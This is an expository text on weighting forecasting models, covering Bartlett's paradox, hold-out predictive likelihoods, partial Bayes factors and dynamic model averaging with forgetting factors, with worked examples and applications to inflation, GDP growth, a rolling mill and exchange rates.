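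| Prior variance | First observation | Other 99 observations | Bayes factor for model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 11.8 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.104 | 8.6 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.0105 | 8.6 | 0.090 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00105 | 8.6 | 0.0090 |

The last three priors are all nearly uninformative, and after one observation they lead to almost identical forecasts. The other 99 observations favour model 1 by 8.6 to 1 under each of them. But the first predictive density has a standard deviation of about 10 under the second prior and 1,000 under the last, so its height at the outcome differs by a factor of 100, and that factor remains in the product of predictive densities as later observations are added.

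Statisticians call this Bartlett's paradox. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) traces it to Bartlett's 1957 comment on a paper by Lindley, whose name is also often given to the effect. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) points out that for any fixed prior variance, a large enough average would still favour model 1. The paradox comes from widening the prior while the data stay the same.

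In a regression, every coefficient with a vague prior contributes a factor like this. Making one prior standard deviation ten times as large divides the odds by about 10, so if one regression has three more predictors than another, doing this for all three divides its odds by about 1,000. A predictor's units also affect the odds. Recording unemployment as a proportion instead of a percentage makes its coefficient 100 times as large, so the same N(0, 100) prior becomes much less vague.

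A flat prior over an infinite range is the limiting case, since its arbitrary constant leaves the Bayes factor undefined. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) explains that the constant is harmless within a single model because it cancels from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' theorem.

### Learning first and scoring afterwards

Eklund and Karlsson's remedy, which Eklund (2006), in *Essays on Forecasting and Bayesian Model Averaging*, presents in full, has five steps:

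1. Split the $T$ observations into a training sample, the first $n$, and a hold-out sample, the remaining $l = T-n$.
2. Use the training sample to turn each model's prior into a posterior for its coefficients and error variance.
3. Compute each model's predictive likelihood for the hold-out sample, $\prod_{t=n+1}^{T} p_k(y_t \mid y^{t-1})$. The parameters keep updating as the outcomes arrive.
4. Multiply each predictive likelihood by the model's original prior weight, and rescale the results to sum to one.
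5. Re-estimate every model on all $T$ observations and average the new forecasts with these weights.

Because of the last step, the split affects only the weights, and each model's own forecast is the same as under ordinary Bayesian model averaging.

In the example above, a training sample of one observation is enough to fix the problem, giving odds of 8.6 to 1 in favour of model 1 under all three vague priors. A flat prior also works if the training sample makes the posterior proper. Its arbitrary constant multiplies both terms of the hold-out predictive likelihood, $p_k(y^T)/p_k(y^n)$, and so cancels.

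### Partial Bayes factors

O'Hagan gave the name "partial Bayes factor" to the ratio of two models' predictive likelihoods over a hold-out sample. By the chain rule, the full Bayes factor is the product of two terms:

$$\frac{p_1(y^T)}{p_2(y^T)} = \underbrace{\frac{p_1(y^n)}{p_2(y^n)}}_{\text{training sample}} \times \underbrace{\frac{p_1(y_{n+1},\dots,y_T \mid y^n)}{p_2(y_{n+1},\dots,y_T \mid y^n)}}_{\text{partial Bayes factor}} .$$

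Posterior odds multiply the prior odds by both terms, while the hold-out weights use only the second. In the earlier example with three outcomes, the first outcome favoured model 1 by 2 to 1, and the other two together favoured model 2, with a Bayes factor of 0.3 for model 1. The full Bayes factor is therefore 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the first outcome is the training sample, the hold-out weights use only the 0.3, and model 1's weight is 0.231 instead of 0.375.

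Andersson and Karlsson note that strict Bayesian updating would start the hold-out period from the models' posterior probabilities after the training sample. That would bring back the weight of 0.375 and the sensitivity to the prior. A forecaster who starts from the original prior weights instead uses the training data to estimate the coefficients but not to weight the models. The weights therefore measure forecasting performance rather than the probability that a model is true. With equal prior weights, the recursive combination is still guaranteed to trail the best model by at most $\ln K$, but only over the hold-out period.

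Other versions of the partial Bayes factor choose the training data differently. *Training samples in objective Bayesian model selection* defines a minimal training sample as one that makes every model's posterior proper and contains no smaller sample that does so. This leaves as much data as possible for the comparison. *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) points out that training removes the arbitrary constants but makes the answer depend on an arbitrary choice of sample. Berger and Pericchi's intrinsic Bayes factor averages over all the minimal training samples, of which there are 9,880 when each contains three of 40 observations.

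Averaging over several splits makes sense for data without a natural order. With a time series, it would mean training a model on 2010 and scoring it on 1995, which is not forecasting, so Eklund and Karlsson prefer one split in time. Either way, forecasters should train every model on the same observations. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) gives an example in which only one of two models had an improper prior and needed training. For some parameter values, the intrinsic Bayes factor made that model more likely to win when the other was true.

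### A smaller penalty for extra predictors

A hold-out sample also changes how heavily the weights penalise large models. Eklund and Karlsson use a "g-prior", which centres the coefficients on zero and makes their prior covariance $c$ times the sampling covariance of the least-squares estimates. A large $c$ means a vague prior. For a model with $k$ predictors and an intercept, the marginal likelihood is then proportional to

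$$(c+1)^{-(k+1)/2}\;S^{-T/2},$$

where $S$ is close to the sum of squared residuals. They set $c$ to 15³ = 3,375, so each extra predictor divides the marginal likelihood by about 58, regardless of how well it forecasts. With 64 observations, a predictor makes up for this if it lowers the sum of squared residuals by about 12 percent.

The marginal likelihood can therefore mistakenly exclude a weak but useful predictor or include one that happened to fit the sample closely. Eklund and Karlsson stress the second error, because with a default prior this formula depends on the data only through the fit to the whole sample. The risk is greatest when there are dozens of candidate series and few observations.

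The hold-out predictive likelihood has three components. One measures the fit to the training sample, and another falls as the hold-out errors grow relative to the variance the model implied. The third is a penalty for size, approximately

$$\left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{(k+1)/2}.$$

If the forecaster holds out 70 percent of the data, each extra predictor multiplies the model's weight by √0.3 = 0.55, a penalty of only 1.8 to 1, and the choice of $c$ hardly matters. With 10 percent held out, the factor is 0.95, so adding a useless predictor reduces the weight by almost nothing.

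This also explains why O'Hagan found that the hold-out sample must grow faster than the training sample for the weights to settle on the true model as data accumulate. Keeping the hold-out at 70 percent does not meet this condition, so the penalty for a useless predictor stays at about 1.8 to 1 however long the record is. Posterior odds are better at finding the true model, if it is among the candidates.

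### Simulations

Eklund and Karlsson tested the method on artificial data with 15 candidate predictors, five of which determine the outcome:

$$y_t = 4 + 2x_{1,t} - x_{5,t} + 1.5x_{7,t} + x_{11,t} + 0.5x_{13,t} + 2.5\,\varepsilon_t .$$

The last five predictors are correlated with the first five, because each is partly a sum of them. In some experiments the researchers made all 15 available. In others, they withheld $x_1$ and $x_7$, so that no candidate model was correct, or reversed the sign of the coefficient on $x_7$ partway through the sample. In each experiment they made 20 forecasts from each of 100 data sets and averaged the root mean squared error.

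| Experiment | Observations | Error, marginal likelihood | Lowest error, hold-out weights | Share held out at lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model available | 100 | 2.610 | 2.601 | 83% |
| True model available | 230 | 2.495 | 2.474 | 77% |
| Two predictors withheld | 230 | 3.611 | 3.551 | 79% |
| Two predictors withheld | 380 | 3.405 | 3.343 | 79% |
| Sign change at period 60 | 230 | 2.726 | 2.689 | 49% |
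| Sign change at period 125 | 230 | 2.831 | 2.808 | 88% |
| Sign change at period 190 | 230 | 3.647 | 3.172 | 36% |

The hold-out weights mostly lowered the error by less than 2 percent, though by 13 percent in the case of the late sign change. The table overstates these gains because it uses the best split, chosen after the fact. Very short hold-outs did badly when nothing changed. With 100 observations and two held out, the error was 3.53.

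With 380 observations and the true model among the candidates, that model received an average weight of 79 percent from the marginal likelihood but 50 percent from the hold-out weights, even with 362 observations held out. The difference in weights barely affected the forecasts, which had errors of about 2.50 under both methods.

The hold-out weights did better when $x_1$ and $x_7$ were missing because the best available forecast then uses nine other predictors, several of them only as substitutes for $x_1$. Hold-out weighting gave weight to most of these substitutes, while weighting by the marginal likelihood mostly favored the predictors in the original equation. A penalty of 58 to 1 per predictor would have this effect, and Eklund and Karlsson suggest Lindley's paradox may be the cause.

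### Swedish inflation

Their application to Swedish inflation produced a much larger gain. They had quarterly data from 1983 to 2003 on 77 predictors and forecast inflation four quarters ahead for each quarter from 1999 to 2003. Only 64 observations were available for the first forecast, and the largest models had 15 predictors, so they could hold out at most 44 of them.

The hold-out weights gave a root mean squared error of 0.94 percentage points, 38 percent lower than the marginal likelihood's 1.52. A random walk, which forecasts that inflation will stay at its current rate, had an error of 1.03. The hold-out weights improved on this simple rule by only 8 percent, so much of their gain over the marginal likelihood came from avoiding its poor forecasts. Even the 8 percent improvement could be due to chance, because it rests on 20 forecasts whose four-quarter spans overlap.

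The marginal likelihood forecasts may have gone wrong because almost all the weight fell on models containing the population shares of two age groups and a housing price index. Population shares move slowly and smoothly, so they can easily match a trend in a short sample. The hold-out weights favoured current inflation, with an average inclusion weight of 0.55, and were less concentrated. For the first forecast, their top model had a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.13 under the marginal likelihood.

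### How much data to hold out

Eklund and Karlsson advise holding out about 70 percent of the data, based on their experiments without a structural break. Slightly higher shares usually gave the lowest errors, but the errors at 70 percent were nearly as low. A longer hold-out makes the comparison less noisy but shortens the training sample, which leaves the coefficients poorly estimated when scoring begins. If the training sample is too small, every model's predictive density is so wide that the scores hardly distinguish between the models.

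The best split between training and hold-out data is different when the data contain a break. When the coefficient changed sign at period 190 of 230, the best hold-out was about 40 percent of the data, because a longer one gave too much influence to the period before the change. When the sign changed at period 60, holding out 75 to 88 percent gave larger errors than weighting by the marginal likelihood did.

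Eklund's thesis also applies the method to GDP growth in six countries, with forecasts for 1994 to 1998. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the best hold-out was between 8 and 26 quarters in five of the six countries, out of more than 130 quarters of data. For Canada, the marginal-likelihood combination had an error 2.03 times that of an autoregression, which uses only past GDP growth. Holding out 104 quarters lowered the ratio only to 2.01, whereas holding out 8 lowered it to 1.11, which was still worse than the autoregression.

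The 70 percent rule is thus a reasonable starting point for stable relationships, but economic relationships are often unstable. Other splits are easy to try if the forecaster has stored each model's log score for every period, because adding up the scores from any later starting point onward gives the log predictive likelihood for that split. If moving the start by a few years reverses the ranking of the models, the weights deserve little confidence.

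### Systems of several variables

The marginal likelihood of a vector autoregression measures fit to all of its variables, so it is a poor basis for weighting models when a forecaster cares about only one variable, such as GDP growth. Andersson and Karlsson therefore integrate the other variables out of the predictive density and score only the density for GDP growth.

With a long hold-out sample, the forecaster also has to decide what the model may know at each date. If the other variables are integrated out of the joint density for 70 held-out quarters, the score for the last quarter will reflect a forecast made without any interest rates from the previous 69. Andersson and Karlsson avoid this by using a product of short-horizon densities,

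$$\prod_{t=n}^{T-h} p_k\!\left(y_{1,t+h} \mid Y^{t}\right),$$

where $y_1$ is the variable of interest, $h$ is the forecast horizon and $Y^t$ contains the data on all the model's variables through period $t$. They can also score several horizons together by using the joint density of $y_1$ at those horizons.

These products depart further from posterior odds. Even one step ahead, the model uses past interest rates to forecast GDP but is not scored on interest rates, so the product is not the marginal likelihood of any data set. If the forecaster scores horizons one to four jointly, most outcomes enter the product four times.

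Andersson and Karlsson tested the method by simulating two related variables, with $y_{1,t} = 0.5\,y_{1,t-1} + 0.5\,y_{2,t-1} + u_{1,t}$, and adding five irrelevant ones. They considered all 42 models that forecast $y_1$ alone or with up to three of the other six variables. Each of the 100 data sets had 100 observations for estimating and weighting the models, plus 12 for testing the forecasts. The table gives the total weight on models that contain $y_2$, and the same total for the irrelevant variable with the highest weight. Under the prior, this total was about 0.19 for each variable.

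| Horizon scored | $y_2$, 30 held out | Strongest irrelevant, 30 held out | $y_2$, 70 held out | Strongest irrelevant, 70 held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 1 to 4 jointly | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| 1, 4 and 8 jointly | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.16 |

One-step scores clearly identified $y_2$, especially with the longer hold-out. Eight-step scores barely moved the weights from the prior, because forecasts that far ahead are wide and similar across models. With 70 observations held out, updating the coefficients every period instead of fixing them after the training sample raised the weight on $y_2$ from 0.92 to 0.97 at one step and from 0.49 to 0.56 at four steps.

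The right variable was easier to identify than the right model. With one-step scores, the true model had the highest weight in 87 percent of the data sets when 30 observations were held out, but in only 70 percent when 70 were held out. Under a prior that made all models equally likely, which favours larger systems, these figures fell to 20 percent with 30 held out and 39 percent with 70.

### Which horizon should set the weights?

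Central banks often need forecasts one or two years ahead, but they could still weight the models by their one-step scores. This should work well if the models are nearly right, because the model that best describes the next quarter then also implies the best forecasts for later ones. The simulations support this, since one-step scores gave some of the best forecasts at short horizons and scores for eight steps alone did worse.

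Andersson and Karlsson got less encouraging results when forecasting American GDP. They weighted 988 models by one-step scores and tested the combination on data from 2000 to 2007. An autoregression's error was 23 percent higher than the combination's at one quarter ahead and 4 percent higher at four quarters. From five quarters on, the autoregression was slightly more accurate.

A model may also forecast well at one horizon and badly at another. Gerard and Nimark (2008), in *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria*, gave each model a separate weight at every horizon. They forecast Australian GDP growth, inflation and the central bank's interest rate jointly, using 13 models of four types:

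- ordinary vector autoregressions;
- Bayesian ones, whose priors pull the coefficients towards simple values;
- factor models, which add a few indices that summarise a large set of economic series;
- a structural model derived from economic theory.

The training sample started at 36 quarters and grew by one quarter at a time. The table shows the total final weight for each type.

| Quarters ahead | Ordinary | Bayesian | Factor | Structural |
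|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

One factor model had a weight of 0.84 for forecasts eight quarters ahead but 0.03 for forecasts one quarter ahead. Using the one-quarter weights for the eight-quarter forecast would have nearly eliminated the model from the combination.

The factor model's point forecasts were no better than those of the Bayesian autoregression with two lags. The autoregression's root mean squared error was as low or lower for all three variables at every horizon, and for the interest rate eight quarters ahead it was 0.51 against 0.60. The factor model received its weight because it described the uncertainty better. The structural model had the lowest error of the three for GDP growth at eight quarters, but its densities were far too wide, so it got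 no weight. Someone who needed only point forecasts would have had little reason to use these weights.

The weights for long horizons are also less certain than they look. Those for eight quarters ahead rest on 19 forecasts, each covering most of the same quarters as the one before. Multiplying the densities counts them as 19 separate pieces of evidence. The leading factor model had a weight of 0.84 and the next one had 0.13, which gives odds of about 6.5 to 1. If eight overlapping forecasts contained only as much information as one, the odds would be about 1.3 to 1. Scoring three variables together concentrates the weights further. When Gerard and Nimark scored GDP growth alone at eight quarters, no model had a weight above 0.20.

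They found no clear evidence that the combined densities outperformed either equal weights on three of the models or the best single model. The test at eight quarters used only 12 combined forecasts, too few to settle the question.

A forecaster with a long hold-out sample can reasonably score the models at the horizon that matters for the forecast's purpose. With only 20 or 30 quarters, one-step scores or a joint score that includes the first step are safer, because long-horizon scores then contain too little independent information to separate the models.

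## Discounting past performance when the best model changes

Under the recursive update, a log score from forty years ago counts as much as last quarter's. If the best model changes, the new best model has to make up its entire earlier deficit in cumulative log score before its weight matches the old one's. Dynamic model averaging (DMA) shortens this delay by discounting past log scores a little every period. However, the weights then keep fluctuating even when one model stays best.

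Suppose model A's log score is 0.1 higher than model B's in every quarter for 25 years. With equal initial weights, the odds in A's favour reach about 22,000 to 1. If the economy then changes and B becomes better by the same margin, the weights take another 25 years to become equal again, and A keeps more than 95 percent of the weight for the first 17 of those years.

### Flattening the weights before each forecast

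Raftery and colleagues add one step to the algorithm. Before each forecast, they raise every weight to the power $\alpha$, a forgetting factor slightly below one, and rescale:

$$w_{k,t\mid t-1} = \frac{w_{k,t-1}^{\,\alpha}}{\sum_j w_{j,t-1}^{\,\alpha}} .$$

The forecaster combines the densities for period $t$ with these flattened weights and, after the outcome, updates them by the usual rule.

A power below one brings the weights closer together without changing their order. With $\alpha = 0.9$, for example, weights of 0.900 and 0.100 become 0.878 and 0.122.

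Here is the earlier example with three outcomes, again with $\alpha$ at 0.9:

| Outcome | Weight of model 1 in the forecast | Combined density | Weight of model 1 after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.667 |
| Second | 0.651 | 0.283 | 0.691 |
| Third | 0.674 | 0.099 | 0.341 |

Flattening raises model 1's weight for the next forecast from 0.341 to 0.356, compared with 0.375 without discounting. Model 1 has a lower weight under DMA because flattening shrank the lead it had built on the first two outcomes, while the effect of its poor forecast of the third was too recent to be discounted much.

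### Log odds with a fading memory

The rescaling cancels when we take the ratio of two weights. Let $d_t$ be the difference between the two models' log scores in period $t$. One pass through both steps then gives

$$\ln\frac{w_{1,t}}{w_{2,t}} = \alpha\,\ln\frac{w_{1,t-1}}{w_{2,t-1}} + d_t ,$$

and substituting this formula into itself back to the first period gives

$$\ln\frac{w_{1,T}}{w_{2,T}} = \alpha^{T}\ln\frac{w_{1,0}}{w_{2,0}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha^{T-t}\,d_t .$$

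The log odds are therefore a sum of log score differences in which older differences count less. In the example, the sum is 0.81 × 0.693 + 0.9 × 0.182 − 1.386 = −0.661, which gives odds of 0.516 and a weight of 0.341. Multiplying the whole sum by 0.9 again gives the log odds for the next forecast.

The influence of the prior odds fades as well. With $\alpha$ at 0.99, prior odds of 14 to 1 count as only 2.6 to 1 after 100 quarters.

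The factor $\alpha$ discounts past scores at the same rate as $\lambda$ discounts past data, so a five-year-old quarterly score keeps about 80 percent of its influence at $\alpha = 0.99$ and about 35 percent at $\alpha = 0.95$. The rule is ordinary Bayesian model averaging (BMA) at $\alpha = 1$, where past scores are not discounted, and it gives the models equal weights for every forecast at $\alpha = 0$, regardless of past performance. The table applies four values of $\alpha$ to models A and B.

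| $\alpha$ | A's weight after 25 years in the lead | Quarters until B draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 49 |
| 0.95 | 0.880 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 0.731 | 7 |

### The hidden Markov chain behind DMA

Raftery and colleagues motivate the method with a hidden Markov chain. In each period one model generates the outcome, but nobody observes which, and the model occasionally changes. A full treatment would need a matrix of the probabilities of moving from each model to every other. For 16,384 inflation regressions, this matrix would have 268 million entries. The coefficients would also depend on which model had generated the outcome in every earlier period, and 17 models have two trillion possible histories after ten periods.

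DMA takes two shortcuts. It updates each model's coefficients as if that model had applied in every period, and it replaces the transition matrix with the power step. Smith and Miller argued in 1986 that leaving the matrix unspecified is not a defect, because the data provide information about the weights but no further information about the matrix. But the weights are no longer posterior probabilities under a fully specified model. Belmonte and Koop (2013), in *Model Switching and Model Averaging in Time-Varying Parameter Regression Models*, describe DMA as an approximation for this reason.

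### Rules that model the switching explicitly

A simpler way to let the best model change is the fixed share rule, which Herbster and Warmuth published in 1998. It replaces the power step with

$$w_{k,t\mid t-1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,w_{k,t-1} + \frac{\varepsilon}{K} .$$

This is the exact Bayesian update for someone who believes that, with probability $\varepsilon$ each period, a new governing model is drawn at random from all $K$ models. In the three-outcome example, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives model 1 an updated weight of 0.338 and a weight of 0.354 in the next forecast, almost the same as DMA with $\alpha = 0.9$.

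The two rules differ more when a weight is tiny. Fixed share raises every model's weight to at least $\varepsilon/K$ before each outcome, however badly the model has done. The power step multiplies the log odds by $\alpha$ each quarter, so with $\alpha$ at 0.99, half the effect of a terrible score remains after 69 quarters. The overconfident inflation model lost by 3 million to 1 in one quarter and then gained 2.8 to 1 in each ordinary quarter. Under DMA with $\alpha$ at 0.99, it needs 14 quarters to draw level, almost as many as with no discounting. Under fixed share with two models and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02, it needs about five.

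The small constant that Raftery and colleagues add against underflow has the same effect as fixed share. Their full formula for the forecast weights is

$$w_{k,t\mid t-1} = \frac{w_{k,t-1}^{\,\alpha}+c}{\sum_j\bigl(w_{j,t-1}^{\,\alpha}+c\bigr)} , \qquad c = \frac{0.001}{K} .$$

If $\alpha$ is one, this is exactly fixed share with $\varepsilon = Kc/(1+Kc)$, or about 0.001, as if the governing model were redrawn at random about once every thousand periods.

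Fixed share also has a guarantee like the one for the undiscounted rule. Pick any sequence of models that changes $m$ times in $T$ periods. Its prior probability is

$$\frac1K\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\right)^{m}\left(1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\right)^{T-1-m},$$

and the combination's total log score can trail the sequence's by at most minus the logarithm of this number. With two models, 160 quarters, two changes and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02, the limit is 11.5. The proof does not carry over to the power step.

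Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij studied a case in which the best model changes although the economy does not. A small regression often forecasts better at first because it has fewer coefficients to estimate, and a larger one overtakes it as data accumulate. Undiscounted weights stay higher for the small regression until the larger one has made up for its worse early forecasts. Their "switch distribution" puts a prior on sequences of models and makes switches less likely over time, so the weights can still settle in the long run.

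Belmonte and Koop compared DMA with a model that estimates the whole transition matrix by simulation. They forecast US consumer price inflation a year ahead from four existing forecasts: a survey of professional forecasters, a survey of consumers, a simple autoregression and a no-change forecast. They repeated the comparison with all 15 regressions that use one or more of the four. The test period ran from 1996 to 2011. The table gives mean squared errors relative to the no-change forecast.

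| Method | Log score, 4 models | Squared error, 4 models | Log score, 15 models | Squared error, 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated switching | −91.48 | 0.401 | −113.53 | 0.614 |
| DMA, α = λ = 0.99 | −90.77 | 0.598 | −90.77 | 0.598 |
| No forgetting, α = λ = 1 | −90.89 | 0.600 | −90.89 | 0.600 |

With four models, estimated switching gave much better point forecasts than DMA and a similar log score. Its weights could jump from near zero to near one within a quarter or two, while DMA's mostly moved gradually. With 15 models, it had 210 free transition probabilities to estimate from about 30 years of data, and its forecasts got much worse. It also took several hours to run, compared with several seconds for DMA.

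Forgetting made almost no difference here, but the treatment of the error variance mattered far more. When Belmonte and Koop held that variance constant, DMA's log score fell from −90.77 to −109.53.

### The rolling mill

Raftery and colleagues tested DMA on a single metal strip about 750 metres long, which gave 19,058 samples. They predicted how far the outgoing thickness would be from its target, where the typical tolerance is 10 microns. The four predictors were the incoming thickness, the roll position, the rolling force and the ratio of outgoing to incoming speed.

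Engineers had used three models for this. Two came from physical principles, and the third, clearly the best, came from exploring the data. Raftery and colleagues averaged these three, and then a larger set of 17 that contained one of the physical models and a model for every combination of the four predictors. They set both forgetting factors to 0.99.

| Method | Mean squared error, samples 26–200 | Errors above 10 microns | Mean squared error, later samples | Errors above 10 microns |
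|---|---|---|---|---|
| First physical model | 243.6 | 86 | 26.2 | 989 |
| Second physical model | 345.5 | 118 | 26.8 | 914 |
| Empirical model | 77.5 | 46 | 20.7 | 523 |
| DMA, 3 models | 76.1 | 45 | 20.7 | 520 |
| DMA, 17 models | 68.9 | 42 | 20.6 | 519 |

In the first 200 samples, when the thickness was still settling and control was hardest, DMA with 17 models had an 11 percent lower mean squared error than the best single model. Later their errors were practically equal. A simple regression on incoming thickness and roll position had a high weight early on, and larger regressions gained weight once there were enough data to estimate them. Van Erven and colleagues describe this pattern.

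The evidence for the early gain is 175 samples from one strip, and most of the gain arose before sample 100. Raftery and colleagues did not report results for undiscounted weights on the same strip, so the gain may come more from averaging over more models than from forgetting. There is stronger evidence that a forecaster who did not know which of 17 models to use lost nothing by averaging them.

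### American inflation

Koop and Korobilis applied DMA to their 16,384 regressions, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2008, and scored the forecasts from 1970 onwards. They also tried dynamic model selection (DMS), which computes the same weights but forecasts with only the highest-weighted model.

The table gives total log scores for inflation measured by the GDP deflator, a broad price index. Higher (less negative) is better.

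| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMA, α = λ = 0.99 | −45.58 | −64.38 | −86.84 |
| DMS, α = λ = 0.99 | −43.26 | −62.17 | −86.10 |
| DMA, α = λ = 0.95 | −59.02 | −69.69 | −84.92 |
| DMS, α = λ = 0.95 | −36.99 | −46.95 | −63.23 |
| DMA, α = 0.99, constant coefficients | −46.74 | −68.10 | −93.25 |
| BMA, α = λ = 1 | −49.85 | −70.86 | −102.87 |
| All predictors, drifting coefficients | −66.00 | −77.80 | −104.45 |
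| Stock and Watson's model | −49.85 | −72.33 | −91.39 |

DMA with both factors at 0.99 beat BMA at every horizon. One quarter ahead, its total log score was 4.3 higher, and 3.1 of that came from discounting the models' past performance while keeping the coefficients constant. Its mean squared error was 6 percent lower than BMA's at one quarter and 15 percent lower at eight quarters. The gains are useful but not dramatic, and the eight-quarter forecasts overlap heavily.

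The weights changed over time. The survey of households' inflation expectations was a poor predictor early in the sample but became the most important after the mid-1980s. The Treasury bill rate was useful in the 1970s, then dropped out abruptly around 1980. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the average number of optional predictors in use was almost always between zero and three.

Koop and Korobilis also compared DMA with the Greenbook, the forecasts prepared by Federal Reserve staff. With both forgetting factors at 0.99, DMA's average absolute error one quarter ahead was 0.80 times that of a random walk, compared with 0.91 times for the Greenbook. Four quarters ahead, the Greenbook was more accurate, with a ratio of 0.84 against DMA's 0.94. With both factors at 0.95, DMA was more accurate than the Greenbook at one quarter and about as accurate at four.

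The results at 0.95 are puzzling because, one quarter ahead, averaging scored worse than BMA while selecting a single model scored best. The number of models probably explains part of this. Even if the leading regression has odds of 150 to 1 over each of the other 16,383, its weight is below 1 percent. Without discounting, the log odds eventually grow large enough to outweigh the number of models, but a low $\alpha$ keeps them small, so thousands of mediocre regressions can dominate the average.

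However, selecting a single model does not reliably beat averaging. Catania and Nonejad forecast the same deflator using somewhat different predictors, data up to 2011 and $\alpha = 0.99$. One quarter ahead, their DMA forecast had a total log score of −98.5, compared with −121.8 for DMS, and selecting a single model raised the mean squared error by 23 percent. Koop and Korobilis add that policymakers may dislike a forecast whose underlying model keeps changing.

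### Layers of discounting

A long memory helps in calm periods but hurts when conditions change suddenly, so a fixed $\alpha$ is a compromise. Bernaciak and Griffin let the amount of discounting vary. In the first layer of their loss discounting framework, they run DMA several times, each with a different $\alpha$. In the second, they treat each run's combined forecast as a model and weight it by its own discounted score. The forecaster then has to choose only the second layer's discount factor.

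Their main simulation had 20 forecasters and about 2,000 periods. Each forecaster's model of the data was correct except for the average level, which jumped repeatedly between −1, 0 and 1. Each assumed a fixed level between −2 and 2, so none was right for long. The first layer used 12 values of $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 1. The table shows average log scores per period.

| Discount factor | DMA | Two layers |
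|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.80 | −0.49 |
| 0.95 | −0.70 | −0.43 |
| 0.90 | −0.63 | −0.42 |
| 0.80 | −0.54 | −0.42 |
| 0.60 | −0.49 | −0.42 |

BMA scored −4.34. DMA scored −0.50 with $\alpha = 0.5$, the value Bernaciak and Griffin chose from the first 250 observations. The two-layer method scored about −0.42 for a wide range of settings, so its density at the outcome was typically about 8 percent higher than that of tuned DMA. The average $\alpha$ in its first layer was close to one in stable stretches and fell sharply after a jump.

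The large gap between BMA and DMA overstates the benefit of discounting. DMA with $\alpha = 1$ does no discounting, yet it scored −0.80. Its only remaining difference from BMA seems to be the constant $c$, which Bernaciak and Griffin set to 10⁻²⁰. After a jump, a forecaster with the right level gains roughly 4 or 5 log points per observation on one whose level is off by one, so it can recover from a weight of 10⁻²⁰ in about ten observations. Under exact BMA, it might need hundreds. In this simulation, the floor that $c$ puts under the weights accounted for most of the improvement, and discounting accounted for the remaining 0.3.

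The simulation suits the method, since the level keeps jumping and one of the forecasters is always nearly right. Currency markets are a harder test. Bernaciak and Griffin jointly forecast nine exchange rates against the dollar each month, using data from 1989 to 2020 and training on the first ten years. With their larger set of 2,048 vector autoregressions, BMA had an average log score of 21.91, DMA scored 22.22 at its best $\alpha$, and two layers scored 22.37. A random walk scored 21.77, and equal weights only 20.82. With a smaller set of 32 models, the best two-layer version scored 22.16 and the best DMA 22.11.

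Bernaciak and Griffin picked these settings after seeing the results. But when they chose the second layer's factor using only the first ten years of data, two layers still scored 22.15 with the smaller set. The average $\alpha$ in the first layer was about 0.75, which gives an effective window of only four months.

Their application to American inflation, with four models and 100 quarterly forecasts, shows where the approach fails. Total log scores were −2.97 for BMA, −2.40 for DMA with $\alpha$ at 0.95, and −2.29 for the best two-layer version, so discounting barely improved the score. Bayesian predictive synthesis, which combines the forecasts by regression and can correct a bias they share, scored 6.10. In six quarters, its mean forecast was higher than those of all four models. Non-negative weights that sum to one cannot produce such a forecast, however quickly they adapt.

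### Choosing the forgetting factor

Raftery and colleagues found that any value between 0.97 and 0.995 gave similar results for the rolling mill. The studies above suggest that this robustness does not hold for other data, because the best value was 0.6 in the simulation and about 0.8 for the currencies.

One solution is to average over several values of $\alpha$. Beckmann and Schüssler (2014), in *Forecasting Equity Premia using Bayesian Dynamic Model Averaging*, assigned equal initial probabilities to six values from zero to one, then updated these probabilities using the predictive likelihood of each value's combined forecast. They applied this to monthly excess returns on the S&P 500, with 36,864 models that differed in their predictors and in how fast their coefficients and variances could change. Over the test period (1947 to 2012), almost all the probability went to 0.99 and 1. The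 choice of weighting scheme hardly affected the log scores, but letting the variance change improved them substantially.

Two sets of monthly financial data led to very different values of $\alpha$, so a forecaster has little reason to trust a default. Koop and Korobilis warn that trying a grid of values for both forgetting factors multiplies the computing time, but most of the extra time comes from $\lambda$, which changes every regression. Trying several values of $\alpha$ is quick because $\alpha$ affects only the weights, which the forecaster can recompute from stored log scores. A fair test should choose $\alpha$ using only scores available before each forecast.

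Recent work applies the same idea to other kinds of forgetting. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) corrects forecast distributions that have become unreliable. It runs five versions of the correction, from fixed to rapidly adapting, and weights them by DMA with an $\alpha$ and a small constant. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) combines regressions with different forgetting factors, but weights them by squared errors instead of predictive likelihoods.

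### The cost when nothing changes

If one model is best throughout, discounting throws away useful evidence. When A's log score is higher than B's by an average of $d$, the log odds fluctuate around $d/(1-\alpha)$ instead of growing without limit. With $d = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, that value is 2, or odds of about 7 to 1.

The weights also fluctuate randomly around this level. Suppose A's normal density is exactly right, and B's has the same variance but a mean that is off by 0.45 standard deviations, so $d$ is 0.1. In the long run, B will have the higher weight in about 16 percent of quarters if $\alpha$ is 0.90, 8 percent if it is 0.95, and 0.1 percent if it is 0.99.

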